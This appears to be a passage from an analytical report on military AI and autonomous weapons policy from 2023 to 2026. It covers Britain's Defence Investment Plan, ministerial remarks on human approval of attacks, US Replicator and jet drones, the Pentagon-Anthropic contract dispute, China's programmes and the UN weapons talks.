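The newspaper presented the remarks as a challenge to the principle that people should always choose the targets of lethal weapons. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that officials were considering lifting "requirements" that people choose targets. The 2022 policy requires human involvement appropriate to the context but does not require people to choose every target, and the ministry accepts that setting parameters before an attack can be enough. So Carns could call for attacks without a person's approval and still promise to follow the rules.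 Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing people from targeting decisions. She thought doing so would still put heavy pressure on the law governing responsibility and the protection of civilians.

In 2024 the government told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. But its submission defined such weapons as ones that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A missile that chooses which tank to hit within an area selected by a planner would not necessarily meet that definition.

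The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* cites Carns's formula as a contradiction. It is one if being "in the loop" means approving each attack, but he may have meant that approval is the normal rule and emergencies justify exceptions, which is coherent. The rule would then depend on who can declare an exception, for how long and against which targets, and his published remarks don't cover any of this. An exception for missiles approaching a ship would change nothing, since Phalanx has worked that way for decades, but much of a front line could be exempt if the exception applied to any unit that loses its radio link.

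His reason is also incomplete, because an enemy's lack of scruples does not by itself make a British weapon more effective. The Lieber Institute article, from a centre at the US military academy at West Point, argues more convincingly that approving each attack requires a working link and enough time, and that electronic warfare removes both. It adds that a person who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is often only "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The article accepts that approval still works with fibre-optic drones and where nobody is jamming. Its argument therefore supports stricter limits on where a drone may search at least as much as it supports fewer limits.

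An accident three weeks earlier shows the risk. On 7 May two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that one theory in the Latvian military was that jamming had confused the drones, which then locked onto the wrong facility by themselves. If this unconfirmed theory is right, jamming, which is a reason people want autonomous targeting, also diverted the drones to a place where autonomous targeting was dangerous.

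The newspaper reports that some officials, like Carns, wanted human involvement to become optional, and that a senior military official had told a London audience in December that machines were "already hunting humans" in Ukraine. In February 2026 the government had begun a review of the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems, saying the rules needed updating for the current threat.

Carns's use of missiles already in service as a precedent fits autonomy creep, in which officials would be expected to make the next step look unremarkable. But this was not silent drift, because the minister told a newspaper that Britain must be able to remove people from the loop. That raised the overall question in public, and the government then left it undecided.

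### What the Investment Plan pays for

Sir Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched the Defence Investment Plan on 30 June 2026. It covers the four financial years to March 2030.

| Programme | Sum over four years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | Connect sensors, deciders and weapons across the services |
| Project ASGARD | £370 million | Expand the Army's targeting network |
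| Collaborative combat aircraft | £300 million | Begin developing jet drones, with a demonstrator flying by 2030 |
| Project NYX | £220 million | Up to 24 armed drones to accompany Apache helicopters by 2030 |
| Taskforce RAID | £100 million | Deliver AI quickly to military units |

The sums are indicative, and the government reserves the right to delay or cancel any of the programmes. Still, the Web's budget has grown from £1 billion in 2025, and the government expects to spend at least £17 billion on the Web and the networks beneath it between 2030 and 2035. The plan places "full operating capability" in the same period. The timetable therefore seems to have slipped from the review's date of 2027, though that date may have referred to a first version.

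According to Drone Wars UK, the ministry has also described ASGARD as "backed by more than £1 billion in funding". That is hard to reconcile with £370 million, even with the £100 million the Army spent over the previous two years. The £1 billion figure matches the review's original sum for the whole Web.

The NYX drones will carry out reconnaissance, precision strikes and electronic warfare. The 24 drones would cost £220 million, or about £9 million each including development, so the Army is unlikely to treat them as expendable. The combat aircraft drones revive an idea that Britain set aside after Taranis, which last flew in 2015. In July the defence minister Luke Pollard named them StormFighter, and BAE Systems and Boeing have put forward designs. The government calls both NYX and StormFighter autonomous, but the plan does not specify whether a person will approve each attack.

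The tasks of Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) are to automate planning, develop swarms, combine intelligence and help forces operate under jamming. It works in bursts of six to nine months and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The government has given it "permissions and operating freedoms" so that delivery can match the speed of software development. The plan doesn't list these freedoms. They may only be freedoms from the slow purchasing rules that have delayed many British programmes, but they could also affect the testing and legal review that a swarm needs.

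Much of the money for autonomy has little to do with choosing targets. Nearly half of the £5 billion goes to the Navy's planned fleet of crewed and uncrewed ships (at least £1.3 billion) and to minehunting drones (£1.1 billion). The drones keep sailors out of minefields and do not attack people. Some of the uncrewed ships will carry missiles, however, so the spending cannot be divided neatly into harmless and lethal autonomy.

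### A permission that is not in the plan

Some commentators have claimed that the plan allows attacks without human approval. MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* says that at least some weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorising each strike.

The plan contains no such line. Its chapters on AI, land forces, aircraft and munitions describe equipment and budgets, and the rest covers subjects such as nuclear submarines, housing and pay. The closest passage is about Proteus, an uncrewed naval helicopter, which has shown that it can "make decisions, and act independently". Proteus flies itself and may one day hunt submarines, but the passage doesn't mention firing a weapon. The claim may combine the plan with what Carns told the Financial Times a month earlier.

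The plan also does not repeat the government's assurance that these weapons need context-appropriate human involvement, although its roughly 80 pages promise armed autonomous drones, swarms and faster targeting. The government promises "clear policy frameworks" for the responsible use of AI but has not yet written them. A spending plan is not the usual place for rules on the use of force, so the omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. Still, the government missed a chance to settle the doubts that Carns had raised.

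Ministers kept the old wording in later statements. Pollard said in a parliamentary answer that Britain would use autonomous weapons responsibly, with context-appropriate human involvement, and that people must remain accountable for decisions on the use of force (UA.News, *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*). His answer accompanied Britain's support for further UN work on these weapons. On 20 October the Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran answered a question about regulating military AI by listing UN, NATO and other discussions that Britain supports, but she did not change or explain the standard (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026).

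The written policy therefore did not change between Carns's remarks and the autumn, although Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and its third defence secretary of the year. The review that began in February and the promised frameworks could still change it. Ministers might not need to change it to allow less human involvement, because the existing wording lets them decide that less is appropriate on a battlefield where signals are jammed.

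### Who checks the ministry

From 2021 an AI Ethics Advisory Panel gave the ministry outside advice. Its members included academics and people from industry, and it had no power to approve or stop a programme. The AI Expert Advisory Group appears to have replaced it. The Investment Plan mentions this "new" group once, in a sentence about outside expertise and the recruitment of specialists, and does not list its members or terms of reference.

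The new name no longer includes the word "ethics". The effect may be small, because a group of experts can discuss ethics under any title and the old panel had no veto. But the old panel had a clear duty to raise ethical objections, and it is uncertain whether anyone outside the ministry now has that duty.

The new Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon exists to get drones into service faster, but the government has also given it a leading part in regulating autonomy. Its staff will understand the technology well, which regulators often do not, but they will also have a strong interest in rules that let their own projects proceed. The ministry must report to Parliament each year on progress with the Investment Plan, starting by July 2027. That report will cover delivery and spending, so it could record that a drone is late without explaining how the drone selects targets.

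Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. Drone Wars UK compiled a list of 26 British programmes that apply AI to warfare, which it believes is the first of its kind. The Ministry of Defence refused to give any details of three RAF projects on the list, called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew how a classifier worked could design decoys against it. The rules for human approval are less sensitive, since an enemy would gain little from knowing, for example, that two officers must agree before an attack.

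In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) adds a concern about Britain's reliance on private contractors to those about secrecy and weak safeguards. Overton works for Action on Armed Violence, a British charity that records the harm done by explosive weapons.

### Data from Ukraine, models from America

On 24 August 2026, during his first foreign trip as prime minister, Burnham signed an agreement that gives Britain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. According to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026), Britain is the first foreign partner with this access and can train its own military software on Ukrainian battlefield data. In return, Ukraine gets help from British researchers and AI companies.

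The data should suit ASGARD particularly well, because British troops in Estonia would face Russian vehicles in weather and countryside much like Ukraine's. But much of the footage reflects the choices of Ukrainian pilots following Ukraine's rules, so British engineers would need to relabel it by British standards.

Burnham announced a partnership on AI and autonomy with the United States on 22 September. An article in War on the Rocks warns that Britain depends on American companies for the most capable models, and that some British policymakers fear a "kill switch" that would let Washington or a supplier cut off access. The article focuses more on national security than on autonomy, but the dependence also affects human control. British testers examine American models largely through the companies' goodwill, and a ministry that cannot inspect a model has to rely on the supplier's account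 of when it fails. The article recommends mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI, but concedes that safeguards could put Britain at a disadvantage against an enemy without them.

### Speed, safety and missing records

The government argues mainly from scale and risk. In its June announcement, it said that Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month and that there were 700 attack drones a day at the height of the war with Iran. Britain cannot match such numbers with crewed aircraft, and a drone can go where a pilot would probably die. Pollard adds that autonomous systems let forces operate in areas an enemy has tried to close to them.

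These are good reasons to buy many cheap drones and to automate the defences against them. At 700 a day, an attack drone is launched about every two minutes, and a tired crew could easily miss one. But the figures aren't evidence that software should choose which people or vehicles to attack. A pilot still picks the target for most drones in Ukraine.

Drone Wars UK calls the British policy "vague to the point of meaninglessness". This is slightly unfair, since the policy would rule out a weapon on which nobody had placed any limits. It sets no minimum beyond that, however. The group's director, Chris Cole, told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will "inevitably mean more civilian casualties".

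His first point is well supported. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that American staff had only days to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. But "inevitably" is too strong, because commanders could, as with Maven, use the time they save to check each target for longer.

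Records could settle much of this disagreement, but Britain is not keeping the ones it needs. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without counts from before and after the Web, ministers cannot show that faster targeting is more accurate, nor can critics show that it kills more civilians. Counting civilian deaths after an air strike is difficult, especially without troops on the ground, but the ministry could start by keeping records from its exercises in Estonia, where the right answers are known.

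Between 2018 and 2026, British software took over more of the work of finding targets, ranking them and matching them with weapons, across whatever area the sensors can cover and against any target in the network. The software learned some of its criteria from examples, and in one trial engineers updated those criteria during a flight. In the published accounts, a person still approves each attack, but the written policy already allowed human involvement to end before launch, and it did not change in 2026.

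## The United States, China and the UN talks, 2023 to 2026

Britain promised a drone swarm in 2019 and still lacked one seven years later. The United States made a similar promise in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that a programme called Replicator would field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help to overcome China's biggest advantage, which was its greater mass of ships, missiles and people.

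### Hundreds instead of thousands

The two years ended in August 2025. Press reports put deliveries in the hundreds and blamed slow production, unreliable equipment and the difficulty of getting drones from different makers to work together.

The first weapon the Pentagon named for Replicator was the Switchblade 600, a heavier version of the munition Britain had ordered. An operator approves its attacks, so "autonomous" mostly described how such systems would fly and coordinate. Replicator also paid for software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones at once. That software could change the human role more than any of the aircraft, because nobody can check the targets of a thousand drones one by one.

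The Pentagon passed the work to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It asked Congress to give the group more than $50 billion for 2027, up from roughly $225 million the year before. A separate programme, Drone Dominance, buys small attack drones like those used in Ukraine, most of which are steered by a pilot.

Replicator was plainly a deliberate choice, because it had a named sponsor, a public target and a stated reason. Hicks set a target for the number of machines, but the Pentagon has published no figure for how many of them one person may supervise.

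### Jets that accompany fighters

The US Air Force is testing two jet drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. They are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters and carry air-to-air missiles. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A that October. Anduril said that even on its aircraft's first flight, a person ordered the takeoff and a computer flew the aircraft, with nobody using a stick and throttle.

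The Air Force separated the software that flies the aircraft from the "mission autonomy" software that works out how to carry out a task. It can therefore replace one company's product with another's, and in early 2026 it tried different suppliers' software in the two jets. This is sensible purchasing, since no single firm can delay the whole fleet. The separation also means that, as with the Switchblade, a later software change could remove the need for a person's approval.

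Officials say a person will authorise the use of weapons. That is more practical for these drones than it was for Taranis, because the fighter pilot may be only a few kilometres away and a short radio link is harder to jam. In December 2025 the MQ-28, a similar drone that Boeing builds in Australia, shot down a target drone with a missile while working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft. This went further than the Taranis trials, which only simulated attacks.

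### The directive and the contract

The American rules on autonomous weapons do not seem to have changed since 2023. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at Exeter, still cites the 25 January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in a working paper (Sari, 2026). A contract that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in February 2026 refers to the same version. Congress has also required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive, which makes it harder to change in secret.

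The policy around the directive changed in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that described military AI as a race and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect software. It required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. This conflicted with Anthropic's contract, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

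The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may conduct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

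On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. American forces attacked Iran the next day with Claude still among their tools. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. In a preliminary ruling in April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different law, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Anthropic from its own contracts.

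Both sides had a reasonable case. It would be odd for a software company to hold a veto that Congress does not have, and a commander cannot stop mid-operation to consult a supplier. But the existing rules offer less protection than the Pentagon suggested. OpenAI's contract, signed as Anthropic's talks collapsed, bars its software from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause allows whatever the directive allows, and the department can rewrite the directive.

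The quarrel probably had little practical effect on weapons, because drones that recognise vehicles use compact image classifiers, not large language models. It matters more to autonomy creep because it forced the Pentagon to argue in public about a limit on autonomy that covered many possible weapons. The Pentagon argued that the government should keep the choice open.

### What China says, shows and has

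Chinese leaders have been more explicit than British or American ones about the overall direction of military AI. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces in his report to the Communist Party congress. Chinese military writers describe "intelligentised" warfare as a stage after mechanised and information-based warfare, when AI would speed up command, intelligence and logistics as well as weapons.

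China's ruling party announced this policy at its congress, so "autonomy creep" describes it poorly. But these texts set the policy's direction without defining its limits. They do not specify when an officer must approve an attack, and no Chinese counterpart to Directive 3000.09 is public.

China's progress is hard to judge from public displays. The parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large combat drones, uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. The parade showed that these vehicles, or at least their shells, exist, but not that their software can tell a tank from a lorry. In early 2026 state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, but this claim was about a demonstration, not an equipped unit. The GJ-11 stealth drone is further along in development. China first paraded it in 2019, and six years later the air force released video of it flying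 with crewed fighters, though the video does not show who would choose its targets.

More is known about China's older weapons. Chinese warships carry automatic guns that do the same job as Phalanx. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an anti-radar munition that searches for its own targets, from Israel, and Chinese industry later produced a similar weapon. The Harpy is the best-documented Chinese weapon of this kind, and its design predates the first writing on intelligentised warfare.

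Purchasing records are a better guide than parades to what the Chinese military wanted. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for CSET, examined thousands of these records and found 343 contracts for AI equipment in 2020, many of them for uncrewed vehicles and for analysing intelligence. Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), also for CSET, examined journal articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, unreliable systems and falling behind the United States. These articles are better evidence of the debate than of the equipment, because Chinese officers who want bigger budgets, like their American counterparts, have a reason to describe their own side as backward.

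### What the experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support. In 2023 the parties told a group of experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). This wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, so governments that wanted one could believe they were drafting it while opponents denied that they were.

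Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock.

Its main achievement is a shared description of the weapons. The June draft, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Shortly before the report's adoption, according to a UN transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record that the paragraph refers to what a system can do, not the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have themselves picked out, such as a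 particular formation. If people give the machine only a category and it selects which objects to attack, the weapon still falls within the description.

On this reading, Phalanx and the Harpy are both lethal autonomous weapons, and so is a Brimstone that crews send to look for tanks in an area. The Brimstones fired near Sebha seem to fall outside the definition, because people had already found that group of vehicles. This exception is hard to reconcile with the emphasis on capability, since the same missile can be used in either way. In den Bosch's answer was that states should read the provisions together.

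In 2018 the Ministry of Defence declined to change its definition because, it said, the UN talks had not reached consensus on one. The talks have now reached consensus, and Britain joined it, so that reason no longer applies. Ministers could reply that the agreed text is only a non-binding working description. Turkey insisted on this point before it would agree, and added that references to human control should not require constant direct control over a weapon.

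### What fell out of the text

The report affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons and that complying with it requires control and human judgement. It also includes measures on reducing risk and on accountability. Negotiators removed a good deal of material to produce it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions, and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Reuters also reported opposition from both countries on the last day (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Austria complained that a few delegations had brought forward fundamental changes at the last minute.

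The loss of explainability and traceability matters most for weapons that use trained classifiers, because engineers often cannot trace a classifier's choices. In den Bosch told delegates that people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement is useful, but an army could claim to know a weapon's likely effects from test results without knowing why it picks one vehicle over another.

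In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had wanted two further limits. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The second, which had appeared in earlier drafts of the text, would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. Without these limits, the text's widest gap is on the type of target a weapon may attack, which is what distinguishes a gun aimed at missiles from a drone that hunts soldiers.

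### What each side wanted next

A week after the experts finished, delegations met to prepare for November's Review Conference, which the convention's parties hold every five years. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records their positions. The table also includes the Red Cross's position, taken from its working paper.

| | Next step it wanted | Reason it gave |
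|---|---|---|
| Russia | Further discussion by the experts | Existing law fully applies, and states should choose their own methods of control |
| United States | A mandate of several years, with specialist subgroups | How existing law applies needs more work |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Rules for new technology should continue to develop |
| India | More time to deliberate | States face different security conditions |
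| United Kingdom | A mandate that builds on the report and has broad support | The convention suits the subject and can draw on legal, military and technical expertise |
| Austria | Negotiation of a protocol | More discussion will not settle what remains |
| Red Cross | Negotiation of a binding instrument in 2027 | People need protection beyond existing law |

Russia went further than the others and argued that autonomous weapons have big advantages that could reduce harm in war. The United States did not repeat this claim, but proposed that governments voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law to such weapons. In a conciliatory statement, Britain called for "meaningful progress" without saying whether that meant a treaty.

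France listed subjects the experts had not settled, including legal reviews of weapons that have been modified and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. These gaps matter because a government that reviews a drone only when it buys it may never examine what the drone does after later updates.

### "Negotiate" and "develop"

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a dispute over observers' rights. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of the Guardian's coverage, describes Russian delaying tactics from the first day. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had not acted in good faith, whereas the Americans had sought a text everyone could accept. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president because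 non-member states had been excluded from negotiations.

The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on the Saturday. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak. Anews reports that the experts will work on it in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The procedural disputes also left the conference without time for its formal review of the convention.

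Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both judgements have some merit. The new mandate covers an instrument itself, not just elements of one as before. But the states that would not accept the verb in 2026 will have the same power to block a treaty in 2028.

Support for a treaty is easy to overstate or understate because the published counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in September that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A year earlier, Brazil had spoken for 42 such states, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 supporters of a treaty at the conference. In October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call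 to negotiate an instrument. Assembly resolutions pass by majority and are not binding, so a government risks little by voting for one.

Supporters could move the work to the General Assembly, where Russia would have no veto. They could also set up a separate process outside the UN, as states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. Either route could produce a stronger treaty, which might discourage even countries that stayed out. But the main producers would probably not sign. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against splitting the subject between forums.

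Britain's position is the hardest to establish. Antena 3 lists it with France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as an opponent of binding law. The list is unreliable, since the same article counts European and NATO states among those open to a protocol, and France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate. Britain joined the consensus in November. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* notes that Britain had previously considered existing law sufficient, while the new process will examine whether the law needs developing. Agreeing to that examination commits Britain to very little, but it is a small move away from its earlier position.

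### Rivals as a cause and as an argument

Hicks cited China to justify Replicator, Hegseth described a race in his strategy, and Al Carns argued that Britain's adversaries would not care about a human in the loop. Rivalry does affect what armies buy. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have countered each other's jamming and drones within months. Chinese interest in intelligentised warfare also grew partly from watching American plans for robotics after 2014, as the analyst Elsa Kania documented in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017).

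A rival's autonomous weapons can give a force a reason to let its own machines choose targets in defence, because people cannot approve every interception when hundreds of drones arrive at once. That argument does not extend to attack. A Chinese drone that picks its own targets would not make an American drone any better at recognising a surrendering soldier. Jamming does give a force a reason to use autonomy in attack, but it would do so even if the rival kept a person in charge of every shot.

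Replicator fits this pattern. Hicks was responding to China's ships, missiles and troops, not to a Chinese fleet of autonomous weapons. Officials may have secret intelligence about such a fleet, but the public evidence is mostly parades and purchasing records, which do not support much confidence that China is ahead. Chinese experts, meanwhile, say the United States is ahead. Both sides could be right, since one may lead in numbers and the other in software, but in each country the claim that the other is ahead also helps to win funding and weaken objections. Even an exaggerated claim can start an arms race if it wins funding for a programme that the other side takes seriously.

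The UN talks also suggest that the United States and Russia wanted to keep their own options open. A government that feared only its rivals' freedom of action should want rules that bind those rivals too, but both countries resisted binding rules and, according to Human Rights Watch, both weakened the text. The United States could answer that it would obey a treaty and Russia would cheat, and the convention has no inspectors to prevent this. That is a serious objection to relying on a treaty alone, but it does not explain the removal of explainability and traceability from a nonbinding document.

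Between 2023 and 2026, American jet drones took over more of the flying and mission tasks, while officials continued to promise that a person would authorise the use of weapons. Public evidence shows no comparable change in the human role or target criteria of China's fielded weapons. The UN text describes autonomous weapons by their functions, but it sets no agreed limit on search area or time, does not exclude people as targets and does not rule out target criteria that a program has learned.
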